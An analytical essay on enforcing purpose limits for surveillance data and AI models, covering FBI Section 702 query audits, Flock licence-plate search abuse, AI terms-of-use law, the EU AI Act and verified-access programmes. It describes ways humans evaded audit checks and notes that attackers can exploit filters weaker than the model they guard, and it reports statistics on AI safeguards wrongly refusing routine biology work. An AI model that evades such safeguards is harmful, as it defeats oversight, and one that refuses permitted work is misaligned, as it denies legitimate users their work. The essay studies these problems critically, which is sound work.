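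Agents failed this test on a large scale. The improper searches that the Department of Justice found in 2020 and 2021 included searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspected participants in the Capitol attack of January 6, 2021, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. A search for one of those donors could have been lawful if the agent had facts linking that donor to a foreign power. Running all the names under one justification showed that the agent did not have such facts for each donor.

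Many of the improper searches were mistakes. The FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the agent opted out, so some agents searched it without knowing. Others misunderstood the standard for when a search was allowed.

### From a menu to a written reason

In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme in secret, found that the FBI's search practices violated the statute and the Constitution. It noted that the FBI, unlike the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center, did not require staff to write down why a search for an American was justified.

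The FBI's first remedy was weak. From 2019, an agent who searched for an American had to give a reason before opening the results, but could pick one from a menu. The options included being the subject of an open investigation or being in contact with a lawful target. In 2021 the court doubted that a menu choice counted as a written statement of facts. The same menu entry can apply to thousands of people, and an agent can select it without thinking about the person being searched for.

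That autumn the FBI replaced the menu with a blank box, in which agents had to explain in their own words why they expected each search to find foreign intelligence. Auditors then discovered that some agents had used workarounds to read search results without filling in the box. In September 2023 the FBI moved the box to before the search, which prevented this. One employee had also avoided giving a reason by labelling an American as a foreigner.

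The FBI made other changes over the same period. In 2021 it excluded Section 702 data from searches by default and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of names. In 2022 it added approvals for searches about politicians, journalists and religious groups. A 2024 law then required a supervisor or lawyer to approve in advance nearly every search for an American, and ordered the Department of Justice to audit all such searches.

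| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans | Share of audited searches that failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | not given |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 0.7% (April 2024 to April 2025) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | not given |

The 2025 count comes from an FBI letter to Congress described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), and the other figures come from the inspector general. The error rates for 2021 and 2022 come from reviews of some of the FBI's searches, while the last error rate covers every search that agents labelled as being about an American.

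The inspector general thought the written reason had probably helped by making agents consider the test and giving auditors something to assess, but did not try to separate its effect from those of the other changes. The default setting clearly accounts for much of the fall in volume. In its own 2026 report, PCLOB, the federal government's privacy and civil liberties board, partly credited advance approval for the drop in violations.

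### What the auditors do with a reason

Each week the FBI sends logs of its searches to the National Security Division, a part of the Department of Justice outside the FBI. The Division's lawyers compare the search terms with the stated reason and the approval form. If something is missing, they ask the agent or the office's lawyer. On visits to field offices they also interview agents and supervisors and may ask about the underlying investigation. They must report every violation to the surveillance court.

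This works because the case file contains much of the information that the planning account of purpose requires and a log lacks, namely what the agent already knew and what the search was supposed to achieve. For example, if an agent writes that a man has been in contact with a foreign intelligence officer, the file should contain some trace of that contact from before the search.

In the year after the 2024 law, the Division reviewed about 9,089 searches for Americans and found 127 violations. Of these, 68 failed the three-part test. Most of the 68 were clerical errors. Agents mistyped a search term in 37 cases, and in 13 they left out an approved filter or searched too broadly. In the other 18, about 0.2% of the searches reviewed, the agent did not have enough facts to justify the search.

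These results are good, but they are stronger evidence about carelessness than about lying. An agent with a real terrorism case could add a personal enemy's name to it, invent a plausible link and get a busy lawyer's signature. The audit would catch this only if someone checked the invented link. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI adjudicated more than 800 matters, found six employees negligent and referred one for possible deliberate or reckless misconduct. We can't tell from these figures whether deliberate abuse is very rare or the audits seldom detect it. The inspector general relied on the Division's judgements and did not recheck individual searches.

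Close auditing can also discourage permitted searches. Some FBI staff told the inspector general that colleagues avoided lawful searches because of the paperwork and the fear of punishment, which they called "FISA jail". None of the agents interviewed admitted to doing this themselves. If the staff are right about their colleagues, some of the fall from 57,094 searches to 5,518 came from lawful searches that were never run, which are the database equivalent of false alarms.

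### The searches nobody logged

An audit of logged searches misses any search the system doesn't log. In August 2024 the National Security Division learned of a filter in the FBI's main database that let an agent open a foreign target's communications, choose a name from a list of people the target had been in touch with, and read that person's messages. The FBI had not treated this as a search, so the system didn't require a reason or approval and kept no record.

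The Division concluded that each use of the filter was legally a search. It had the FBI switch the tool off in early 2025 and later restore it with the usual prompts and logging. The Division could not reconstruct the earlier searches, but it assessed that most would have met the test because the filter only narrowed a search that was itself probably lawful. That reasoning is plausible for the part of the test about foreign intelligence. It is weaker for the rules that protect Americans, since an agent could start with a lawful search for a foreigner and use the filter to read one American's emails.

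Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the official totals for 2024 and 2025 are meaningless as a measure of how often the FBI searched for Americans, and that the overall compliance rate is unknown. The claim about the totals is correct. The low error rate among logged searches is still valid, but it covers only the searches that agents ran through the monitored route.

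The problem may be wider. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, cites press reports of a classified 2026 opinion by the surveillance court. According to those reports, the FBI, the NSA and the CIA were all using a second, similar filter.

Section 702 expired in June 2026, but existing court orders let the agencies continue collecting until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* dates the court's latest approval to March 2026, citing lawmakers and their aides. The government must submit its search rules for each approval, so those rules presumably remain in force too. The 2024 law's requirement to audit every search was due to end by April 20, 2026. Baratta (2026) reported in November, in *Intelligence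 Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, that the programme's supporters in Congress want to revive it through the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform it, takes over.

Opponents of a simple renewal want a judge to approve searches for Americans' messages. Just Security calculates that requiring a warrant only when the American turns out to have communicated with a target would cut applications by 62% to 98%. With the 5,518 searches reported for 2024, that would leave about 110 to 2,100 applications a year, though the unlogged searches would add more. A judge would examine the agent's reason before the search instead of after it, but would still depend on the agent to state the facts honestly.

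### What police typed into Flock

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars and read their licence plates. Thousands of American police forces use them, and many share their data, so an officer in Texas can look for a car in Illinois. The officer has to enter a reason first. Flock logs the search, and each agency whose cameras the officer searched can see the entry.

That last feature exposed more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. The log containing these searches came from the police in Danville, Illinois. Researchers obtained it through a public records request, and the news site 404 Media published an analysis of it in May 2025. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Illinois law forbids police from sharing plate data to enforce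 immigration law or other states' abortion bans.

The same month, 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for one woman. The reason in the log was "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. The log entry wasn't enough to tell whether that was the purpose of the search. Months later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained case records showing that his deputies had opened a death investigation over the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

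Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias said outside agencies had searched data from the Chicago suburb of Mount Prospect 262 times for immigration matters between January and April 2025. In August, an audit by his office found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies.

The company also began to reject searches of cameras in states such as Illinois when the stated reason contained words like "immigration" or "abortion". This stops officers who don't know the law, but one who does can type "investigation" and run the same search. The filter also prevents the kind of log entries that exposed the breaches, so the log may look cleaner while the searches continue. Flock later added a menu of offence types, although the FBI had replaced its own menu with free text in 2021 because menu entries revealed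 too little.

Some officers also lie about why they are searching. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock more than 200 times to follow his former girlfriend and her new partner. He entered reasons such as a drug investigation, so the searches would have looked like ordinary police work to anyone who read only the log.

### How vague reasons defeat an audit

If officers type "investigation" as the reason for every search, lawful or not, the entry doesn't help an auditor tell which searches were lawful. An auditor can check a specific reason, even a false one. If an officer enters "burglary, case 4417," the auditor can look up whether that case is a burglary and whether its file mentions the car the officer looked up.

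Suppose a police force runs 10,000 searches a year and it takes 15 minutes to compare a search with its case file. Checking every search would take 2,500 hours, but checking a random sample of 300 would take 75 hours. If 2% of searches were improper and the files revealed them, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. If only 0.1% were improper, the chance would be about 26%. If the search log has no case numbers, the auditor must ask each officer what they were working on months ago, and the officer can name whichever case best justifies the search.

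The same applies to the intelligence analyst's table of contacts. If every analyst wrote "national security" in a "purpose" field, the provider would gain no evidence from it. A case number would help only someone with access to the case file.

### What exposed each breach

| Case | What exposed the problem | Could the overseer check the facts behind the use? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 on Azure | Journalists' sources | No, only billing, contracts and company emails | Microsoft cut services after the data had apparently moved |
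| Project Nimbus | No published finding of a breach | Google expected that it couldn't do so fully | Leaked terms reportedly bar suspension |
| Logged FBI searches | Government auditors reading reasons and approvals | Yes, through agents and case files | Reports to the court, retraining, tighter rules |
| The FBI's filter tool | Government auditors who learned how the tool worked | No, because the system kept no record | New logging, with past searches lost |
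| Flock searches | Reporters and researchers reading reasons in public records | Sometimes, through later records requests | Investigations, withdrawn access, word filters |

Holding the data made surprisingly little difference to detecting misuse. Microsoft had the recordings on its own servers but learned about them from a newspaper. The Department of Justice lawyers who found the FBI's violations can't log in to the FBI's database, but they can demand an explanation from the person who ran the search. Microsoft could not do that with an Israeli intelligence officer.

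Flock is the intermediate case. Its search logs included reasons, and many agencies held copies, some in states with strong public records laws, so no single police force could keep its searches secret. But the reporters were lucky that officers wrote down what they were doing, probably because they saw nothing wrong with it or didn't expect anyone to read it. Published cases of misuse make officers less likely to be so candid. The FBI's system depends less on candour because a second person has to approve the reason and the file has to support it.

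The FBI's auditors work for the government they audit, which is a weakness. The bureau's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and in spring 2025 the FBI eliminated the office's assistant director position and moved the office under another division. The inspector general found the current auditing valuable but would not conclude from one good year that the problems were over.

These auditors also enforce only the government's own rules. The National Security Division checks searches against a statute and court-approved procedures, not against an agency's promises to its suppliers. A provider that writes a purpose limit into its contract does not get the Division's right to question agents or open their files.

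## Can contracts and law enforce a limit that monitoring cannot?

A contract seldom lets a provider inspect a customer's files, but the threat of a penalty may deter some customers from forbidden uses even when the provider sees very little. How well this works depends on the size of the penalty, who can impose it, and how likely the customer is to face it.

### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a customer gains G from a forbidden use, and there is a probability p that someone catches the customer and imposes a penalty F. A customer who cares only about the expected result will obey the rule if

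p × F > G

If a breach has a 2% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $50 million to deter a customer who would gain $1 million from it. If the provider can prove only half of the breaches it detects, the customer's chance of paying falls to 1%, and the penalty must exceed $100 million.

Providers can rarely impose a penalty large enough to deter violations. Their main sanction is to end the service, which costs the customer roughly what it takes to switch to another model. If switching costs $200,000, a customer who gains $1 million by breaking the terms comes out ahead even if the provider is certain to find out. Termination is a serious threat only to customers who have built their business around one model.

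A provider cannot rely on a $50 million penalty clause in the contract. American courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that sets damages far above any plausible loss, and a provider loses little money when a customer misuses an output it has paid for. Most of the harm falls on people who have no contract with the customer, such as residents whose records an agency merges.

The formula also fits government agencies poorly, because taxpayers would pay the fine and the officials who ordered the surveillance may want it however large the fine is.

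### Are AI terms of use enforceable?

Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that many of these terms may be unenforceable under American law, so a provider that went to court might not win. When they wrote, providers had suspended accounts, but no model developer had asked a court for damages or an injunction against a user who broke its terms.

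An ordinary software licence is powerful because the owner holds a copyright, so a user who breaks the conditions loses permission to copy the software and becomes an infringer. AI outputs probably have no copyright because they have no human author, and many providers disclaim ownership of them anyway. The model's weights may not be copyrightable either, since they are numbers produced by a training process and may count as purely functional.

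That leaves a claim for breach of contract under state law. But federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Many courts ask whether the claim has an "extra element" beyond copying, and federal appeals courts disagree about when a contract supplies one. In a 2024 case over scraping posts from the social network X, Judge William Alsup held that X could not use its terms to create what was in effect a private copyright system for posts it didn't own.

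A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a data broker has a model compile a table of contacts and sells the table, the buyer never accepted the provider's usage policy. Computer crime law doesn't help either, because the Supreme Court has held that when someone is allowed to access a system, misusing it is not hacking.

Henderson and Lemley think terms that forbid customers to train rival models are the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because they restrict copying and competition. They think terms against harmful uses have a better chance of being enforced. In their hypothetical case, OpenAI sues a group for breach of contract after it pastes ChatGPT's replies into social media for a disinformation campaign. The group copied text, but OpenAI could argue that it objects to the deception and the damage to its own reputation. Henderson and Lemley think specific terms with little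 connection to copying may survive, while vague ones will face more trouble.

"No mass surveillance" should do fairly well by that test, because a provider that objects to an agency tracking millions of residents doesn't care who copies the tables. The bigger obstacle is proving a violation. A lawsuit would help, since an American court can order a customer to hand over internal documents. But the provider first needs enough facts to make a plausible complaint, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold classified evidence.

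The best reply to Henderson and Lemley is that a provider that hosts its own model seldom needs a court, because it can close the account at once and leave the customer to sue. Companies may also obey a doubtful term to avoid a long lawsuit, even one they would probably win. Research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan found that people feel they should keep contracts that no court would enforce. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge these effects but worry that the terms influence the wrong people. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to get around the model's safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research, so it may discourage people who test the model's safety, while criminals ignore it.

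### Licences for open weights

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot stop misuse by closing a user's account. Anyone who downloads the weights can pass them on, and later recipients may never have seen the licence. Copyright would solve this problem, because an owner can sue for infringement without a contract. Doubt about whether copyright protects weights is therefore most damaging to open-weight licences.

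Meta sent takedown requests under American copyright law to sites that hosted unofficial copies of Llama, but eventually gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests. Once a recipient formally contests such a request, the company usually has to sue to keep the file offline. Meta would then have had to defend its claim to own the weights.

The licence for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, forbids using the model to harass people. Users nonetheless modified open image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley found no private lawsuits against those users. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued companies behind websites that offered to make such images. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so the city didn't have to show that anyone had accepted a licence. The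 EU has since banned AI systems that generate such images, and the ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

A legislature can also support a licence term with a legal duty. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers to put a hidden marker in AI-generated content and to make licensees keep it. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled the marker must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The statute then requires the licensee to stop using the system, whether or not the provider owns a copyright.

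### Who decides what is lawful?

Contracts with governments have further problems. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that suppliers routinely restrict the government's use of their products. When an agency buys commercial software on commercial terms, the vendor's usage policy is the starting point. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies were instead "other transactions", which are exempt from the usual procurement regulations, so each side has only the rights it negotiated.

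*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) looks at what happens when such an agreement permits every lawful use. The government decides what the law allows and acts on that decision, and often no one else interprets the rule at that moment. OpenAI's limits refer to the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes and the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. If officials interpret those authorities as allowing more, the limits may loosen without anyone amending the contract.

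OpenAI says the agreement applies these laws and policies as they stood when it signed, which would be a real restriction. The excerpt it published gives only limited support for this. The excerpt cites the weapons directive with its date, January 25, 2023, but the public hasn't seen the wording that would show whether later versions also apply.

The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's surveillance ban creates a second loophole, because Americans' records can be collected alongside those of foreign targets. An agency could use the model to build thousands of tables of foreign suspects' contacts, many of which include Americans, and later search the saved tables for those Americans without using the model again. Tillipman argues that the word may defeat the whole ban unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include the foreseeable collection of such records, or sets procedures for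 handling them.

Repeating the law in a contract still has some value, because it lets OpenAI sue for breach when it generally couldn't sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights.

Any such remedy would come late, perhaps months or years after the use in question. Under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute must usually keep working and seek money afterwards. Other transaction agreements are exempt from the statute that governs those disputes, so the supplier has only the procedure it negotiated. Terminating the contract withdraws the model but can't undo what the agency did with it, and termination may not be possible. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had ordered the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

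A provider's limit is harder to enforce when an agency gets the model through an integrator, a company that builds other firms' models into larger systems. Palantir, whose Maven system ran Claude, is an example. The provider has a contract with the integrator, and the integrator has a separate one with the agency. If the agency crosses the provider's limit, the provider may have a claim only against the integrator, which may have promised the agency more than the provider allowed. The integrator also has little reason to report its own customer.

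OpenAI's classifiers could block a forbidden use before it happens, which Tillipman considers potentially the most meaningful protection in the deal. But the published terms don't settle what happens if a classifier blocks something lawful. In the memo that required "any lawful use" clauses, the Pentagon also told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests that it would expect OpenAI to remove the block. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a similar clause that would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's policies.

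### Should vendors set limits on the state?

A democratic argument supports the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic. Voters can replace a government and a legislature can change the law, but nobody elects an AI company, which can rewrite its policy overnight or negotiate exceptions in private. If suppliers set different limits, an army's rules would depend on which product it had bought. A company that can veto surveillance it considers wrong could also veto an operation that might hurt its sales abroad.

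This argument is strong when a legislature has debated and approved a practice, but much weaker when officials apply an old statute to something its drafters never considered, under an interpretation no court has reviewed. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) describes lawfulness as a minimum standard. An agency may legally obtain each of its datasets, some from commercial brokers, and then use AI to infer people's networks and intentions from the combined data, a practice few legislators have voted on.

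A supplier that declines to sell for one purpose also doesn't govern anyone if the agency can buy elsewhere. The objection is stronger if only one or two companies make a model good enough for the job, or if the military already depends on one of them.

Henderson, Lemley and Tillipman all think public law should set the limits on use. Henderson and Lemley distrust usage policies because companies write them in their own interest. Tillipman has a similar objection to "any lawful use", since the government interprets the phrase to suit itself.

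### A European ban that depends on purpose

The EU has done this for a short list of practices. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, forbids employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns.

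A program that listens to phone calls and labels each speaker calm or angry produces the same labels in legal and illegal uses. Whether a use is legal depends on whose emotions the company tracks and what it does with the result. The table applies examples from the guidelines to this program and similar ones.

| Purpose | Status under the emotion rule |
|---|---|
| Helping call-centre staff deal with angry customers | Legal |
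| Tracking the staff's own anger | Illegal |
| Training staff, with no results going to managers who decide on pay or promotion | Legal |
| Assessing job applicants | Illegal |
| Detecting burnout among staff | Illegal, because the medical exception doesn't cover general well-being |
| Detecting stress that creates a specific danger around hazardous machines | Legal, if the employer doesn't also use the data to judge performance |

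A use that is legal under this rule may still break data protection or employment law. The rule has a large gap for language models because written text is not biometric data. An employer who asks a chatbot which staff emails sound resentful falls outside the ban.

The Act doesn't cover the intelligence analyst either. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. A police force that uses face recognition to find a suspect must follow the Act, but an intelligence agency that uses the same software to gather intelligence doesn't have to, even if the vendor also sells it to the police.

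### What the EU expects of providers

The Commission expects companies not to release a general-purpose AI system that is reasonably likely to behave, or be directly used, in a prohibited way. It also expects them to build in safeguards where feasible and proportionate, and to forbid the banned practices in their terms of use. For example, OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* tells customers not to infer emotions at work or in schools unless the medical or safety exception applies.

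According to the guidelines, a provider may be able to do little more when a ban depends on a very specific purpose. The provider of a general-purpose system may be unable to tell whether a customer is using it in a workplace or whether an exception applies. Depending on how it supplies the system and what information it has, the provider may need to monitor for misuse, but it must not monitor its customers' activities generally. It is expected to act if someone reports a customer's misuse or if it discovers the misuse through its own checks.

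I think this division of responsibility is sensible. The customer remains responsible for its own use, and the Commission doesn't ask a provider to infer a purpose that isn't in the evidence. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means.

### What evidence can regulators demand?

Regulators have a clear advantage over providers because they can look for evidence where the customer keeps it. According to the guidelines, national authorities get their powers from the AI Act and a 2019 EU regulation on product safety. The 2019 regulation lets them demand documents and inspect business premises without warning. In the call-centre case, an inspector could check three things that would not be in the model provider's logs: whether the program analyses the employee's side of the call, who receives the scores, and whether the scores appear in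 performance reviews.

The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Evaluating the model would show that it can detect anger, but not which employers use it to watch their staff.

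EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert* notes that the maximum fines under the Act are higher, at €35 million or 7% of global turnover, and that authorities can have a system withdrawn from the market. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, 7% is €70 million. At a 2% chance of detection, even that fine would deter only violations worth less than €1.4 million to the company. If inspections and complaints raised the chance to 20%, the threshold would rise to €14 million.

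So far there is little evidence of how well this works. For the first 18 months, Article 5 was in force but the rules for enforcing it weren't. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, said that member states were still designating their authorities, although the deadline was August 2025. It also recorded member states' view that they lacked practical experience and concrete cases. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that in March the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries.

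Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office handles systems offered by the same company that made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest, which would include a typical call-centre product built on another company's model. The countries that were slowest to appoint an authority may therefore also be the slowest to enforce the ban on emotion tracking.

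### What Congress has left open

The United States regulates the military's use of AI largely through individual contracts, which Tillipman criticises. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes apply to agencies regardless of what a contract permits, but Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should decide how those laws apply to new AI capabilities.

The warrant requirement proposed for Section 702 searches would partly address this by putting an outside check on the search before any model receives the results. It wouldn't cover location records that an agency buys from a broker, or a model's ranking of targets for an attack.

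A statute could do several things that a supplier's contract can't. It would bind the agency whichever company's model it used, so the agency couldn't avoid the limit by switching suppliers. It could define surveillance to include purchased data and the by-products of foreign searches. Congress could also give an inspector general or a court the right to inspect the agency's files, as it did when it ordered audits of the FBI's searches. Without that right, a ban on mass surveillance would still depend on the agency's own account of what it was doing.

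### Who can report a breach?

Employees who report violations can make a penalty far more effective, because they often know the purpose that a monitor has to guess. Suppose 30 people know about a forbidden programme and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 26%, and the penalty needed to deter a $1 million gain falls from $50 million to about $3.8 million. If fear of retaliation cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the combined chance falls to about 3% and the penalty needed rises to about $34 million.

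The AI Office has opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with the providers of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower directive, which forbids retaliation, to people who report breaches. Someone at the call centre who discovers that managers are scoring staff moods would normally go instead to the national authority, where anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain.

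An American official who sees an agency cross a provider's limit may have only a breach of contract to report if the use is lawful, and telling the provider about a classified programme could be a crime. If a statute banned the same use, the official could take the evidence to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, which can lawfully receive classified information.

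## Can a restriction be rewritten around something that can be checked?

A provider that can't verify compliance with a rule about users' purposes can try replacing it with a rule about something it can check. Legislators want to prevent dangerous driving, for example, but drivers and police officers could argue about what was dangerous, so legislators set speed limits, which a camera can check. A speed limit is a proxy rule, meaning it regulates an observable fact that stands in for a purpose or a harm.

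### The two errors of a proxy rule

A proxy rule forbids some harmless conduct and permits some harmful conduct. A speed limit of 100 km/h forbids driving at 110 on an empty road in good weather but allows 95 in thick fog. Even cameras that caught every breach wouldn't correct these errors, which come from the rule itself. A monitor's false alarms and misses, by contrast, are mistakes about whether someone broke the rule.

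The mathematical limit on monitors also applies to proxy rules, so a fact that is equally common in permitted and forbidden uses is useless as a proxy. A useful proxy rule has to either rely on information from outside the exchange with the model, such as a passport or a case number, or make the forbidden use less worthwhile for anyone who complies with it.

Customers also adapt to rules. An agency that has to state its purpose can enter whatever will be approved and lose nothing by doing so. SALT II's negotiators avoided this problem by accepting only visible features that affected what an aircraft could do. For an AI rule, it helps to ask what a customer with a forbidden purpose would lose by obeying it.

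### Who the user is

Providers have put most of their effort into checking identity. Wybitul, who used the question about viral surface proteins to show that harm depends on who asks, proposes a system that refuses ambiguous requests by default and unlocks them for verified users. It has four steps:

1. Experts divide a field into content categories. They split a dangerous project, such as growing a pathogen, into separate pieces of knowledge, and rate each piece by how often it serves harmless and harmful ends.
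2. The provider chooses a check for each category. In biology, anyone might read basic facts, while instructions for gene editing would require proof of identity and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate.
3. As the model answers, a classifier decides which category the answer falls into, and the system looks up whether the user has passed the check.
4. The system responds in proportion. If the classifier is confident, an unverified user gets a refusal that names the missing check. If it is unsure, the system may answer but keep a fuller log and review the answer first.

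The classifier is the hardest part to build. A provider could train a separate model for each level of access, but might need dozens. A filter outside the model is practical today, but it is sometimes less capable than the model it checks, which attackers can exploit. Wybitul also sketches an untested design that stores each field's sensitive knowledge in its own module inside the model. An attacker who kept a module from switching on to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge in it.

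Wybitul's argument is strongest for requests that providers already refuse. Verification lets honest users get these requests answered, and those who don't want to verify are no worse off. It doesn't reduce safety as long as the checks keep out nearly everyone with bad intentions.

Requiring verification for answers that are now freely available has drawbacks. Wybitul estimates that a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries to Claude. For comparison, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against dangerous content, wrongly refused about 0.5%. An identity check costs less than $2 per user, but certificates aren't available in every country, and the provider ends up with a record linking real names to sensitive questions.

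The proposal also depends on splitting a harmful project into pieces, some of which honest users rarely need. Wybitul concedes that this won't always work. For example, almost every investigation needs a table of contacts like the intelligence analyst's.

*Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay by the AI security company Irregular, explains why identity checks suit expert knowledge better. Few people need advanced attack techniques, and most of them work for known organisations that can prove who they are. Merging names and phone numbers is ordinary office work, so checking everyone who asks for it would burden a huge number of people.

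### Verified access for security work

OpenAI began checking the identity of security researchers in February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request whose answer can help someone repair software or attack it. By April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company was focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on who gets the most sensitive abilities. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

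The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the company's equivalent, which has had three levels since October.

| Level | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking repairs |
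| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations, with a few exceptions | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |

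Applicants have to prove more at the higher levels. For Defense Access, Anthropic checks the applicant's identity, asks what security work they do, and aims to decide within two days. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a redacted report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

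Both companies also try to ensure that the person using an account is the one they verified. OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical security key. Anthropic makes organisations replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will stop accepting them for Defense Access. These rules would have hampered the hacker who used stolen keys to attack European political parties for a month.

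Verified users must still follow the usage policy. At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. By default, it retains members' data and has people review automated flags. Customers already exempt from data retention for its most capable models can stay exempt.

OpenAI forbids members to use Daybreak on systems they neither own nor have permission to test, or to pass their access on to customers. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs separate approval. Projects that use it with zero data retention must also run Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse in records kept in the customer's own storage.

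Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical fault in its checks, apologised, and told them to reapply.

### Verified access for biology

OpenAI's specialised biology models, GPT-Rosalind, have been available worldwide to eligible organisations since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels: Discovery, for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research, for the most advanced work. Moving from Discovery to Research requires a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery users, whom it has vetted less, more strictly than Research users.

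A separate programme gives organisations access to OpenAI's general models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits a customer to the uses in its approved application, which must fit the institution's mission. The customer must also have channels for reporting misconduct, name someone to watch for insider threats, and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. These terms rely on people at the institution, who can see what happens in the laboratory and may know why a colleague asked a question when OpenAI doesn't.

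Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the company's biology safeguards for vetted professionals. It was invitation-only in September, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026).

### How often do safeguards block honest users?

The best figures come from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At release, a classifier passed almost all biology questions to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. Most of these questions were harmless, such as how to read a lab result. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the handovers by about 85% in the company's own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

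For every 1,000 questions Fable 5 passed on before the change, it would now pass on about 150. Anthropic doesn't say what share of these are harmless. The company still deliberately blocked virology, toxicology and molecule design, so the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

*Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from LatchBio, a company that sells software to biologists, found that models that refused more of the harmful tasks also refused more of the routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). LatchBio thinks the models were reacting to technical words such as "pathogen". SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found a similar trade-off, but the questions that cautious models wrongly refused were mostly closely related to dangerous knowledge. SecureBio expects a clearer definition of what to refuse to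 help. That should work for facts that are dangerous in anyone's hands, but a rule based on content can't distinguish a permitted use from a forbidden one when both require the same fact.

None of these figures covers verified users. Anthropic warns them that its safeguards may still block some permitted work, and OpenAI warns them that it may block requests too ambiguous to complete safely. The programme pages don't state how often this happens.

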